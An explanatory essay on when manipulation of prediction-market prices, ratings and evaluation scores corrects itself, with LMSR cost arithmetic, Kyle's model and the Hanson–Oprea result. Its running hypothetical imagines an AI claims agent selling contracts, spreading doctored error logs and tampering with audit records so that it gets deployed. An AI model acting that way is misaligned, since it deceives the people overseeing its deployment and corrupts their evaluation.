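# When manipulation of forecasts, ratings and evaluation scores corrects itself, and when it does not

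## What does it mean for a manipulated signal to correct itself?

An aggregation signal is a single number that pools the inputs of many people or programs, such as the price in a betting market, a hotel's average star rating, or an AI model's score on a set of test questions. People act on these numbers, so anyone who gains or loses from what they do has a reason to push the number up or down. Anyone who does so is a manipulator, whether or not the push itself makes money.

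A manipulated signal corrects itself when other people's responses move it back towards the value it would have had without the manipulation. Economists have developed this idea mostly for prediction markets, where people can profit by betting against a false price. It is much less clear whether the idea applies to ratings and test scores, where nobody can place such a bet.

### How bets become a probability

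The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress* (2026) describes prediction markets as exchanges that specialise in event contracts, which let people trade on whether a specific event will happen. The events mentioned in PBS's *Iran war puts prediction markets back in the spotlight* include elections, sports and a rumoured secret finale of the series *Stranger Things*.

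Suppose a company has built an AI agent that handles insurance claims, and an outside auditor will test it in June on 1,000 old claims. A contract pays $1 if the agent gets more than 20 of them wrong, and nothing otherwise. It trades at 30 cents. Someone who thinks the chance of failure is 40 percent expects 40 cents from a contract that costs 30, and buys. Someone who thinks it is 20 percent sells or, equivalently, buys the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the agent passes and costs about 70 cents. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until neither side sees much more to gain. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) explain in *Prediction Markets* that the price can therefore be read as the market's estimate of a probability, here 30 percent. This assumes that traders care only about their expected gain, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz find reasonable for small sums. But an employee who would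 lose a job if the agent failed might pay 35 cents for the contract as insurance, and the price would then overstate the chance of failure.

Now suppose the company will put the agent into use in May if the price is below 20 cents, and the agent is allowed to trade. Similar programs already trade in research settings. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) places language models in an experimental market as traders with private information, and *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tests trading agents on replayed market data. If training has rewarded the agent for completing long jobs, it has a motive to get the price below 20 cents, even if it has no feelings about the outcome, because it can't complete any jobs unless it is in use.

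Suppose the agent sells until the price is 15 cents. Anyone who still believes the probability is 30 percent can now pay 15 cents for a contract they think is worth 30 cents on average. A person who takes that bet is a correcting trader, and the further the agent pushes the price, the better the bet becomes. The case for self-correction in markets rests on this incentive. The market also has informed traders, who have private knowledge of the likely outcome, like an engineer who has seen the agent's error logs, and noise traders, who place orders that have nothing to do with the contract's true value, perhaps because they need cash that day.

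How much the agent has to spend depends on the orders waiting in the market. Many exchanges keep an order book, which lists the prices at which people offer to buy (bids) and sell (asks) and the number of contracts on offer at each price. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread. A large buyer takes the cheapest asks first and then moves on to more expensive ones, which raises the price. *When Predictions Become News*, an essay on the partnership between CNN and the exchange Kalshi, examines the order book from December 2025 for a contract on JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election. A trader would have needed a little over $30,000 to raise the last price from 30 cents to 33. The money needed to move the price by a given amount at a given moment is a measure of the market's depth. The order book for the 2028 Ohio Senate race had a much wider spread and far fewer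 contracts on offer, so a large price move would have been cheap.

A market like the Ohio one, with few traders, little money and little depth, is called a thin market. Liquidity is a looser term for how easy it is to buy or sell near the current price. It covers depth, spread and how quickly new orders arrive after a big trade has used up the old ones. Self-correction depends on those new orders, which a snapshot of the order book does not show.

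When traders are scarce, a market maker can keep trade going by always quoting prices at which it will buy and sell. It can be a person or a program. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes the program behind many markets on the platform Manifold. The program holds *y* yes contracts and *n* no contracts, quotes *n*/(*n* + *y*) as the price of yes, and sets each trade so that the product *y* × *n* stays the same. With 100 of each, the price is 50 cents. A trader who spends $10 on yes receives about 19 contracts, and the price rises to about 55 cents. If the program holds 1,000 of each, the same $10 raises the price by half a cent.

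Settlement is the step in which the exchange decides which contracts pay and then pays the winners. It decides by consulting a source or rule it stated in advance, which in the example is the auditor's report.

A hotel rating never settles, because no later event will prove what the hotel deserved. Suppose 100 guests have given an average of 4.0 stars and the owner adds 20 false five-star reviews, which lifts the average to 4.17. A guest who knows the rating is inflated can add an honest three-star review, but this lowers the average by only about a hundredth of a star and earns the guest nothing. An evaluation score, such as the share of test questions that an AI model answers correctly, differs again, because the answers come from the system whose score is at stake. Another laboratory can rerun the test on fresh questions, but it earns nothing from the score by doing so.

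### The Policy Analysis Market

Complaints about manipulated betting prices go back at least to 1916. *When Predictions Become News* recounts that Democrats called the New York betting market on the presidential election rigged when Charles Evans Hughes led Woodrow Wilson. The dispute that economists writing on prediction markets still cite concerned a small project funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, which began funding work on prediction markets in 2001. Robin Hanson, an economist on the team, describes the project in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders were to forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth, among other things, in eight Middle Eastern countries, which would have taken about a hundred markets. The planners had wanted to cover the whole world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit charged too much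 for judging afterwards how much instability there had been. A budget of $50,000 for subsidising trade limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. Because so many people worried about price manipulation, the team ran laboratory experiments on it from the start.

On 28 July 2003 Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project as a government betting parlour on terrorism. Its web page had shown, in a faint background image, sample contracts on the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. In *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Wyden asked why terrorists would not go online and bet, whether to "mislead American authorities about their plans" or to make money. The secretary of defense cancelled the programme the next morning. Hanson calls the charge that people could have bet on individual terrorist attacks false, though the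 sample contracts gave critics some reason to make it.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz (2003) argued in *Terrorism* that if trading is anonymous, someone could manipulate the price, particularly in a market with few participants, and give the government a false sense of security or an equally dangerous false alarm. If trading is not anonymous, he argued, people who know something about terrorism will stay away and the market will have no purpose. The planned market was open to manipulation of this kind. A limit of a few tens of dollars per bet restricts each trader who would correct the price as much as it restricts a manipulator.

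Evidence from stock markets is consistent with Stiglitz's worry. In *Stock Market Manipulations*, Aggarwal and Wu (2006) collected 142 cases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's enforcement records for 1990 to 2001 and found that most occurred in small, illiquid markets. Because the sample includes only cases in which the regulator acted, we cannot tell from it how common manipulation was or how often it failed.

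Hanson answered the critics in *Foul Play in Information Markets*, a chapter in a 2006 volume that Hahn and Tetlock edited. He pointed out that people with an interest in a policy also pressure expert committees and in-house forecasters, where nobody earns money by countering that pressure. In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) went further, with a model in which a manipulator can make the price more accurate.

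The affair also shows why outsiders find manipulation hard to recognise. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that an offshore exchange listed a contract that would pay $100 if John Poindexter, the official whose office housed the project, left office by the end of August. It traded at about $40. On 31 July the price jumped to around $80 within minutes of the first reports that he would resign, hours before the news was widely known. Poindexter did resign, but someone who saw only the price at lunchtime could not have told whether news or manipulation had moved it.

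### Four ways to push a signal

Wyden's question mixed two different schemes, misleading the authorities and profiting from an attack. The literature on manipulation has since distinguished between such schemes, and the insurance agent could choose any of four.

The simplest way to manipulate a signal is to trade, as in the example above, or to vote if the signal is a rating. Trading costs the manipulator money whenever they buy at too high a price or sell at too low a price, but some manipulators don't mind. In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham study a manipulator who wants the predicted probability to be as high as possible and doesn't care about profit or loss. The insurance agent doesn't care either, but wants the probability to be as low as possible.

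It could instead feed false information to the people who trade or vote, for instance by circulating a doctored summary of its own error logs. Aggarwal and Wu discuss Jonathan Lebed, a New Jersey teenager who made $800,000 by moving share prices 11 times with posts on Yahoo Finance. This kind of manipulation is harder for a market to undo, because traders correct a price when it departs from their beliefs, and here the false information has shifted their beliefs along with the price.

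A manipulator can also target the event itself or the measurement of it. In *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, Nechepurenko (2026) distinguishes outcome manipulation in the narrow sense, which changes what happens in the world, from resolution manipulation, which interferes with the process that turns evidence about the event into a payout. The agent might obtain the audit claims in advance or tamper with the auditor's record. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) documents traders pushing the reference price on which a bet pays. Betting against the manipulator is then no remedy, because the false price is becoming the one that determines the payout.

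Finally, one party can pose as many, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that, without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Their effect depends on what the signal counts. A rating counts each reviewer, so a thousand false guests get a thousand votes, whereas a market price responds to the amount of money bet, so $1,000 moves it equally far whether it comes from one account or a thousand. In markets, false accounts are mainly useful for getting around limits on how much each person may bet, such as the $500 cap at the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange for election forecasts.

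### What counts as correction

Go back to the simple case, in which the agent sells and the price drops from 30 cents to 15. A week later it stands at 27. It is tempting to say that the market has undone 12 of the 15 cents, or 80 percent. But suppose that in the same week the auditor announced stricter marking, and that without the agent's sales the price would have risen to 35. The remaining distortion is then 8 cents, and the market has undone only 7 of the 15, or 47 percent. This share is the reversion:

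reversion after time *t* = 1 − (distortion remaining at *t*) / (size of the original push)

where the distortion is the gap between the actual price and the price the market would have had. Nobody can observe that second price in a single market. Rasooly and Rozzi got round the difficulty with chance. In 817 Manifold markets they placed, at random, a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, a bet that lowered it by five, or no bet at all, and the markets they left alone showed how prices would have moved anyway. Other traders undid part of the push, but its effect was still visible after 60 days.

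In that experiment, the price reverted fairly quickly in the first week and then more slowly. The model in the same paper predicts this pattern, because traders earn less from correcting the price as it nears its old value. Reversion over two months may be fast enough for a contract that settles in three years, but it is useless for one that settles within a week.

A full return to the old price is useful only if the old price was accurate, so accuracy needs its own test, which requires many markets. Across many contracts priced at 30 cents, the event should happen about 30 percent of the time, and the errors should be small on average. In a chapter in Hahn and Tetlock, Hanson proposes comparing those errors with the errors of other forecasting methods the organisation could use, rather than with perfection. For example, Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that in the week before four US presidential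 elections, the Iowa markets missed the parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, while the final Gallup polls missed by 2.1. Hanson also warns that if terrorists could arrange for the largest attacks to fall where the forecast was most wrong, the average error might shrink while the harm grew.

A manipulated price may also affect a decision before anyone corrects it. Suppose the insurance agent sells an hour before the company's meeting in May. The price falls to 15 cents, the company deploys as the agent wanted, and by the next morning correcting traders have brought the price back to 30. The reversion is fast and complete, and a day's distortion hardly shows in any long-run measure of accuracy. *When Predictions Become News* suggests that exchanges report prices averaged over time or weighted by trading volume for anything shown on television. A company could read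 its market in the same way, which would force a manipulator to hold the price down for longer.

Doubt about a market price can also do harm when nobody has manipulated it. In an experiment in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers chose policies with a market price to guide them. They used the price too little when manipulators were present, and suspicion of manipulation alone led them to choose worse policies.

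## What does it cost to move a market price and keep it there?

Suppose the insurance company changes its rule and will use the claims agent unless the price of the failure contracts is above 50 cents. A rival firm that wants to prevent this can buy contracts until the price rises from 30 cents to 60. If an automated market maker sells the contracts, a formula gives both the cost of raising the price and the profit anyone can expect from bringing it back down.

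### The cost of a push

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, set out the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which had become the usual automated market maker for prediction markets by the time of Chen and Pennock's *Designing Markets for Prediction* (2010). The program keeps track of *Y*, the number of yes contracts that traders hold, and *N*, the number of no contracts. For each purchase it charges the amount by which the purchase raises the function

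*C* = *b* ln(exp(*Y*/*b*) + exp(*N*/*b*))

where ln is the natural logarithm, exp is its inverse, and *b* is a number that the market's sponsor chooses in advance. For a very small purchase, this makes the price of a yes contract

*p* = exp(*Y*/*b*) / (exp(*Y*/*b*) + exp(*N*/*b*))

and the price of a no contract 1 − *p*. Combining the two formulas gives *C* = *N* − *b* ln(1 − *p*). Buying yes leaves *N* unchanged, so raising the price from *p* to *p′* costs

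*b* ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p′*))

With *b* = 1,000, the rival pays 1,000 × ln(0.7/0.4), or about $560. Because *Y* − *N* = *b* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), it receives about 1,253 contracts. If the agent fails the audit, the rival makes $693, and if the agent passes, the rival loses the $560. When the true probability of failure is 30 percent, the expected loss is 0.7 × $560 − 0.3 × $693, or about $184. In general, when *p* is the true probability, the expected loss is

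*b* × [*p* ln(*p*/*p′*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p′*))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of *p′* from *p*. It measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only when the two are the same.

Someone who knows that 30 percent is right can now buy "no" contracts until the price of "yes" is back at 30 cents. The 1,253 contracts cost $693 and are worth $877 on average, so the expected profit is again $184. *When should an expert make a prediction?* (2016) shows that, in general, a trader who moves an LMSR price to the true probability expects to earn the divergence between the old price and that probability, scaled by *b*, which the sponsor chooses. The rival's $560 and the correcting trader's $693 add up to $1,253, exactly enough to pay whichever of them wins. The market maker therefore neither gains nor loses, and the rival's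 expected loss is the correcting trader's expected profit.

Greater depth therefore raises the cost of an attack and the reward for correcting the price by the same factor. With *b* = 10,000, the rival would need $5,600, and the correcting trader could expect to earn $1,840.

The table gives the cost of other pushes from 30 cents, with *b* = 1,000 and a true probability of 30 percent.

| Price after the push | Money spent | Contracts bought | Expected loss |
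|---|---|---|---|
| 33 cents | $44 | 139 | $2 |
| 40 cents | $154 | 442 | $22 |
| 60 cents | $560 | 1,253 | $184 |
| 90 cents | $1,946 | 3,045 | $1,033 |
| 99 cents | $4,248 | 5,442 | $2,616 |

Small distortions cost very little, although pushing a price close to certainty is expensive. A push of 30 cents has an expected cost nearly 90 times that of a push of 3 cents. The reward for correcting the price shrinks in the same way, so whoever moves it from 33 cents back to 30 can expect to earn $2, which may not be worth the trouble.

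### Why correction can stop early

So far a dollar paid after the audit has counted as a dollar today. Suppose instead that the audit is three years away and that money earns 5 percent a year elsewhere. A no contract still pays 70 cents on average, but 70 cents in three years is worth only 0.70/1.05³ today, or 60.5 cents. A risk-neutral correcting trader, who cares only about the average result, stops buying when no costs 60.5 cents and yes costs 39.5. With *T* years to settlement and an outside return of *r*, the stopping price after an upward push is

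1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*

If the price is pushed down instead, the same trader would buy yes only at about 26 cents (0.30/1.05³) or less. Between 26 and 40 cents, nobody with these beliefs and alternatives has a reason to trade. The range extends further above 30 cents than below it because a bet against the event ties up more money than a bet on it. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, credits the analysis of this asymmetry to a 2012 paper by Antweiler, which concluded that the asymmetry draws prices towards 50 cents in markets that resolve far in the future.

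Planning to sell early doesn't solve the problem for the correcting trader. The stopping price is 36.5 cents with two years left and 33.3 cents with one year left, so a no contract bought at the stopping price gains only the 5 percent a year that the money would have earned anyway.

Depth does not help here either, because the stopping price does not depend on *b*. Depth only changes how much it costs to reach that price. With *b* = 1,000, the rival can push the price from 30 cents to 39.5 for $146, of which it expects to lose about $20, and it gives up another $23 in interest. If the company had set its threshold at 35 cents, this would have been enough to cross it, and no risk-neutral trader would have had a reason to respond.

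Market prices show that traders do require a return for locking up their money. For months in 2025, Polymarket contracts that paid if Jesus Christ did not return that year traded at around 96 cents. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) uses this market to illustrate its argument that a price is a probability multiplied by a discount for locked-up money. The paper estimates the discount from Polymarket contracts that stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and never reversed sharply. Depending on the method, traders required an average return of about 3 to 7 percent a year. Some of that return may pay for remaining doubt about the outcome, so the estimates are likely to be somewhat high. At these rates, the stopping price in the three-year example would be between 36 and 43 cents.

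Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest. Kalshi pays 3.50 percent a year on cash and open positions if the account averages at least $250. Polymarket pays 4 percent on positions in eligible markets, which it says is meant to keep long-term pricing accurate. If the correcting trader earned 3.5 percent on the whole amount at stake, the stopping price would fall from 39.5 cents to about 33. But both exchanges calculate interest on a position's current market value. If a trader buys "no" at 50 cents and a manipulator pushes its price down to 40, the trader earns interest on only 40 cents.

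Maresca tested such interest payments in 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2. Traders held 75 percent of their wealth in contracts at the end of trading when the event was four days away, but only 17 percent when it was two years away. Interest raised the two-year share to 62 percent. Without interest, the final price was off by 0.72 percentage points more in the two-year markets than in the four-day markets, and interest removed about 83 percent of that extra error. An extended version of Antweiler's model had predicted a bias of about 6 points, and Page and Clemen had found a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 points on the exchange Intrade in markets more than 100 days from expiry.

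The small bias is limited evidence that the price would resist manipulation, because nobody in the simulation was trying to move it. A market in which traders commit a sixth of their wealth may price an event well until someone tries to manipulate it. Maresca suggests that paying interest could make markets on distant events harder to manipulate by bringing in more money, which is plausible but untested. Gebele and Matthes note that Polymarket's scheme may also draw money away from correcting prices elsewhere, because a trader who holds equal numbers of yes and no contracts in an eligible market collects 4 percent without betting on the outcome. They do not yet see this effect clearly in the data.

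Fees also stop correction early, though usually by less. Until 20 November 2026, Polymarket charged traders who accepted an existing offer in a political market 0.04 × *p* × (1 − *p*) per contract at price *p*, or just under a cent at 30 cents. In an LMSR market with *b* = 1,000, the same fee would cost the rival about $12 to push the price to 60 cents and the correcting trader about $12 to push it back. With no delay before settlement, correction would stop at about 31 cents. Traders who posted an offer and waited for someone to accept it paid nothing, so the fee applied to whoever corrected the price quickly. InGame, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that Robinhood charged a flat 2 cents per contract, which would stop correction at 32 cents.

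Most people also dislike risk. A correcting trader who moves the price from 60 cents back to 30 loses $693 if the agent fails, which has a 30% chance of happening. A trader who has $2,000 in total and values money logarithmically (halving that wealth would hurt as much as doubling it would please) would stop at about 40 cents, even if the audit were tomorrow. A second trader of the same kind would then move the price to about 33 cents, so risk aversion matters most when few people are watching the market.

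### One push or many

If no other trader reacts, the rival can raise the price before the company's meeting, sell its 1,253 contracts back afterwards, and recover the whole $560, less any fees. This works because the total that an LMSR charges for a series of trades depends only on where they start and end, a property that *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on markets for combined bets, calls path independence. Apart from fees, the rival loses money on average only if other traders push the price back before it sells, or if it keeps the contracts until settlement.

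Holding the price up against repeated correction is much more expensive. Suppose the company uses the average price over 24 hours, and correcting traders bring the price back to 30 cents ten minutes after each push. To raise the average from 30 cents to 40, the rival must keep the price at 60 for eight hours, which takes 48 pushes. It spends about $26,900 and expects to lose $8,800. The correcting traders expect to gain that $8,800, but together they must put up about $33,300 and leave it in the market until settlement, and they may not have that much. If nobody corrects the price, averaging gives the company little protection, because the rival can hold its contracts for eight hours and then sell them back.

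How far a manipulator moves the price also depends on the order of trades. In Huang and Shoham's model, a manipulator who trades after the honest trader moves the price as far as possible, because nobody is left to respond.

The same arithmetic works for an order book. In Andrew Hall's Vance example from *When Predictions Become News*, moving the price from 30 cents to 33 took a little over $30,000. If the offers were spread evenly over that range, the buyer would have received about 95,000 contracts. At a true probability of 30 percent, the expected loss would have been about $1,400, less than 5 percent of the money spent. An LMSR would need a *b* of about 685,000 to match the order book's depth over that range.

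Hall presumed that other traders would reverse such a move instantly. The payout alone would not have been enough reason to do so, since a "no" contract bought at 67 cents and worth 70 cents on average returns about 4.5 percent over almost three years. Kalshi also pays interest on the contract, but traders with money already in a Kalshi account earn that interest on cash too. A fast reversal would have to come mainly from traders who expected to resell within hours or days.

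The thinly traded Ohio Senate market could be manipulated more cheaply. Suppose the highest bid is 20 cents and the lowest ask is 40. A manipulator can buy a few contracts at 40 cents, which then becomes the reported price because it is the last price traded. A trader who thinks the contract is worth 30 cents will consider that price too high but can't profit by selling, because the highest bid is still 20. Hall recommends that broadcasters leave such markets out of their coverage.

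### Paying for depth

A sponsor can pay for a deeper market by funding an LMSR market maker, and knows in advance the most it can lose. Hanson's rule pays each trader the difference between a score for the new price and a score for the old one. The scores in between cancel, so the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last prices, and pushes that other traders fully undo add nothing to it. If the market opens at 50 cents, the sponsor loses the most when traders push the price all the way to the correct answer. That loss is *b* ln 2, or $693 when *b* = 1,000. The loss is usually smaller. If traders move the price from 50 cents to 30 and the true probability is 30 percent, the sponsor loses $82 on average. Hanson shows that sponsors minimise their expected cost by opening the market at their own best estimate.

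The protection is still expensive for the sponsor when a manipulator has a lot to gain. The sponsor would have to set *b* at about 544,000 to give the manipulator an expected loss of $100,000 on a single push from 30 cents to 60, and would risk up to $377,000 if the market opened at 50 cents. A rival that stood to gain millions might pay the $100,000, though it would have to pay again each time traders restored the price.

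Depth also limits how far honest traders can correct a price. An engineer who knows the true probability is 60 percent and has $500 to spend can move the price from 30 cents to about 58 cents when *b* = 1,000, but only to about 33 cents when *b* = 10,000. Chen and Pennock call the choice of *b* "more art than science", and they describe a variant by Othman and colleagues in which *b* grows as people trade.

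Exchanges with order books pay for depth in other ways. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* programme pays traders daily to keep offers open near the middle of the spread, and its *Maker Rebates* programme gives them a share of the fees that other traders pay. Depth matters most when a large, unexplained order arrives, but these traders, unlike an LMSR, can withdraw their offers when that happens.

Tetlock and Hahn (2007), in *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers*, argue that whoever uses the price to make a decision should pay for the liquidity. In their example, a farmer must decide how much effort to put into planting, and weather experts can pay to learn more about this year's rainfall. If only the experts want to trade, an ordinary market maker will stay out because it would lose to them on average. The experts then can't profit from research, so they don't do any. The farmer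 can afford to make the market at a loss because the price leads to a better planting decision, and that gain outweighs the loss.

Even so, the farmer pays for less liquidity than would be best for society. The experts keep part of the gain as profit, so information costs the farmer more than it costs to produce. If the price is public, other people also use it for free. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats *b* as the price a sponsor pays for information and raises the same problem of free use. To get around this problem, Tetlock and Hahn suggest that the farmer place a random order whose size nobody else knows. The order gives the experts someone to trade against, and the farmer can then subtract its effect from the price.

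They then add a stakeholder who gains or loses from the farmer's decision and trades to influence it, as the rival does in the insurance example. The farmer's subsidy makes both the expert and the stakeholder trade more, but it increases the expert's trading more, so the price becomes more informative. The subsidy helps most in markets that would otherwise have very little liquidity. This result depends on an expert who knows the rainfall perfectly, pays nothing for the knowledge and can trade without limit. It also depends on the market maker knowing how strong the stakeholder's motive tends to be, and that the stakeholder is as likely to want to push the price up as down.

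## Can a manipulator make a market price more accurate?

When the rival firm pushed up the price of the failure contract, its expected loss became someone else's expected profit. Hanson and Oprea argued that when traders know someone may be about to lose money in this way, some of them may pay to study the question, and the price can end up more accurate than if nobody had wanted to manipulate it. Their argument adapts a model of trading without manipulation. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* cites their result as part of a literature that has largely concluded that manipulation need not make prices less accurate.

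### Trading with someone who may know more

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) describes a market with one informed trader, some noise traders, and market makers who compete to fill everyone's orders. The model requires a contract that can pay many different amounts, so suppose the insurance contract pays 2.5 cents for each of the 1,000 claims that the agent gets wrong. Traders expect 20 errors, so the contract is worth 50 cents on average. Its value *v* follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 20 cents, or 8 errors. This distribution allows a negative number of errors, but the chance is less than 1 percent and the model ignores it.

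Everyone trades once. The informed trader learns *v* and orders *x* contracts, where a negative *x* means a sale. At the same time, the noise traders together order *u* contracts. This number is also normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100, and is independent of *v*. The market maker sees only the total, *x* + *u*, and fills all the orders at one price, its best estimate of *v* given that total. Competition forces it to choose this price. Kyle points out that an auction between two risk-neutral bidders who saw only the total would have the same result. The market maker therefore breaks even on average, unlike the LMSR program.

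Suppose the price rises by some amount *λ* for each contract in the total, starting from *p*₀ = 50 cents:

*p* = *p*₀ + *λ*(*x* + *u*)

The noise orders average zero, so the informed trader expects a profit of (*v* − *p*₀ − *λx*) × *x*. This profit is largest when *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/(2*λ*). With a larger order, the trader would lose more from the worse price than they would gain from the extra contracts.

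The market maker knows that the informed trader reasons like this, and has to work out how much an extra contract in the total should change its estimate of *v*. If the informed trader orders *β*(*v* − *p*₀) contracts, the answer is *βσᵥ*²/(*β*²*σᵥ*² + *σᵤ*²), where *σᵥ* is the standard deviation of the value and *σᵤ* that of the noise orders. In equilibrium this must equal *λ*, and *β* must equal 1/(2*λ*). Both hold only when

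*λ* = *σᵥ*/(2*σᵤ*)

In the example, *λ* is $0.001, so ten extra contracts raise the price by a cent. If the agent is going to make 28 errors, the contract is worth 70 cents. The informed trader buys 100 contracts, which raises the price to 60 cents on average, and makes an average of 10 cents on each, or $10 in total. Over all possible values of *v*, the average profit is ½*σᵥσᵤ*, which is also $10, and the noise traders lose that $10.

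The market maker can infer *v* only partly from the total order, because the order includes noise. The variance of *v* (the square of its standard deviation) is 0.04 before trading. Once the price is known, it drops to *σᵥ*²/2, or 0.02, so the typical error falls from 20 cents to about 14.

The amount of noise does not appear in *σᵥ*²/2. If the standard deviation of the noise orders doubles to 200, each contract moves the price half as far, and the informed trader orders twice as many. The trader's profit doubles to $20, but the price is as accurate as before. Kyle also studies a market with many rounds of trading. As trading becomes continuous, the final price reflects everything the informed trader knows, and doubling the noise still changes the profit but not the price's accuracy.

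### When traders have to pay for information

So far the informed trader has learned *v* for free. Suppose instead that learning it costs $15, perhaps as a fee to a consultant who tests the agent on similar claims. When the noise orders have a standard deviation of 100, a trader who knew *v* would earn only $10 on average before the fee, so nobody pays it. The price stays at 50 cents and the variance stays at 0.04. When the standard deviation is 200, the trader would earn $20, so one trader pays the fee. The added noise has therefore made the price more accurate, reducing the variance to 0.02.

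The study would not be worthwhile for a second trader, because two traders who both knew *v* would compete and earn only $9.43 each. In general, *n* such traders each earn *σᵥσᵤ*/((*n* + 1)√*n*) on average, and the remaining variance is *σᵥ*²/(*n* + 1). The table shows the results of these formulas for larger amounts of noise.

| Standard deviation of noise orders | Traders who pay $15 to learn *v* | Average profit of each, before the $15 | Remaining variance | Typical error |
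|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | none | 0.040 | 20 cents |
| 200 | 1 | $20.00 | 0.020 | 14 cents |
| 400 | 2 | $18.86 | 0.013 | 12 cents |
| 1,000 | 4 | $20.00 | 0.008 | 9 cents |

These figures assume that the market maker knows how many traders have paid to study, though not what they learned. If traders could study in secret, a market maker who expected nobody to be informed would quote 50 cents whatever the orders were. A trader could then pay the $15 and buy or sell any number of contracts at that price, so an outcome in which nobody studies would not be stable.

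Hanson's chapter *Foul Play in Information Markets* makes the same argument in words. When traders expect more noise, they bet more on what they already know and put more effort into finding things out. The larger bets can at best cancel the added noise, so any improvement in accuracy has to come from the extra research. The chapter adds that markets with more trading tend to be more accurate. This is weak evidence for the argument, because questions that many people follow tend to attract both more trading and more public information.

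### A manipulator with an unknown target

Hanson and Oprea model a market in which one trader cares about profit, like everyone else, but also wants the price to be close to some target. This preference is quadratic, so missing the target by 20 cents is four times as bad as missing it by 10. The other traders know only the target's average and how widely it varies. In this model the average target has no effect on prices, and a more variable target can make prices more accurate on average.

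Adding the rival firm to the example above shows how this works. Suppose that missing its target *t* is as bad for the rival as losing *w*(*p* − *t*)² dollars, with *w* = 2,000, so that a miss of 10 cents is as bad as losing $20. The rival orders *m* contracts. The other traders expect it to order *m̄* on average, and the market maker subtracts *m̄* from the total before setting the price. The rival's order therefore changes the average price by *λ*(*m* − *m̄*), and its expected trading loss is *λm*(*m* − *m̄*). The rival chooses *m* to keep the sum of this loss and the cost of missing the target as small as possible. With *t̄* for the average target, the solution is

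*m̄* = 2*w*(*t̄* − *p*₀)

*m* − *m̄* = *w*(*t* − *t̄*)/(1 + *wλ*)

Suppose everyone expects the rival to aim for about 60 cents. The formula gives an expected order of 400 contracts, which the market maker subtracts from the total, so the average price stays at 50 cents. If the rival bought nothing, the total would be 400 contracts lower than expected. The market maker would take this as a sign that someone knew the agent was good, and with *λ* = $0.0005 the price would fall by 20 cents. So the rival buys 400 contracts just to keep the price where it would be if everyone knew there was no rival. It loses no money on them on average, because it buys them at a fair price.

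The price moves only when the rival's order differs from what the others expected. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of about 17 cents. At the same *λ*, the unexpected part of the rival's order has a standard deviation of 173 contracts. Variances of unrelated orders add, and 100² + 173² is about 200², so the rival and the noise traders together produce as much noise as in the second row of the table. One trader now pays the consultant's $15 fee, which makes *λ* equal to $0.0005 as assumed, and the variance falls from 0.04 to 0.02. That trader earns $20 on average, with $5 coming from the noise traders and $15 from the rival, whose losses therefore cover the fee.

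If everyone had known the rival's exact target, its order would have added no noise, and nobody would have paid for the study. A target that varied only a little would not have helped either, because the study is not worth $15 until the total noise reaches a standard deviation of 150. In Hanson and Oprea's model, traders choose how much information to buy, so accuracy can improve gradually. Hanson and Oprea wrote in their 2004 draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, that a more variable target increases accuracy, but in the published abstract they wrote only that it can.

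In Kyle's market, the market maker discounts the rival's order in advance, and the informed trader's order partly offsets whatever error is left. The market clears only once, so traders can't see a false price and then bet against it, as they did in the previous section.

### One trade and the average over many

In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson defended the result against the writer Matt Yglesias, who had argued that coal and oil interests would gladly lose money in a market on climate change if the price helped them block legislation. One reader objected that the same argument seemed to apply to insiders. Suppose a quick look at a question suggests a probability of 60 percent, thorough research suggests 65, and one insider has data that point to 64. If the market prevents a manipulator from moving the price to 66, why doesn't it also prevent the insider from moving it to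 64?

Hanson argues that the possibility of manipulation makes a market price more accurate ex ante, because it draws in more trading and research. This is an average over all the targets a manipulator might have and all the information anyone might hold. Ex post, taking everyone else's actions as given, any purchase still raises the price, whatever the buyer's motive.

So the price responds in the same way to an informed trader's order as to a manipulator's. In the example, an unexpected order for 100 contracts raises the price by 5 cents whether it comes from the informed trader, the rival or a noise trader. The informed trader still has an effect because their orders tend to be in the right direction, and because they order twice as many contracts as they would if the noise were half as large.

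A single act of manipulation can therefore succeed. If the rival wants a price of 90 cents when everyone expected 60, it buys 700 contracts instead of 400 and raises the price by 15 cents on average. But if it wants only 50 cents, it buys 300, and the price falls by 5 cents because the others had expected it to buy more. These errors cancel out over all the possible targets.

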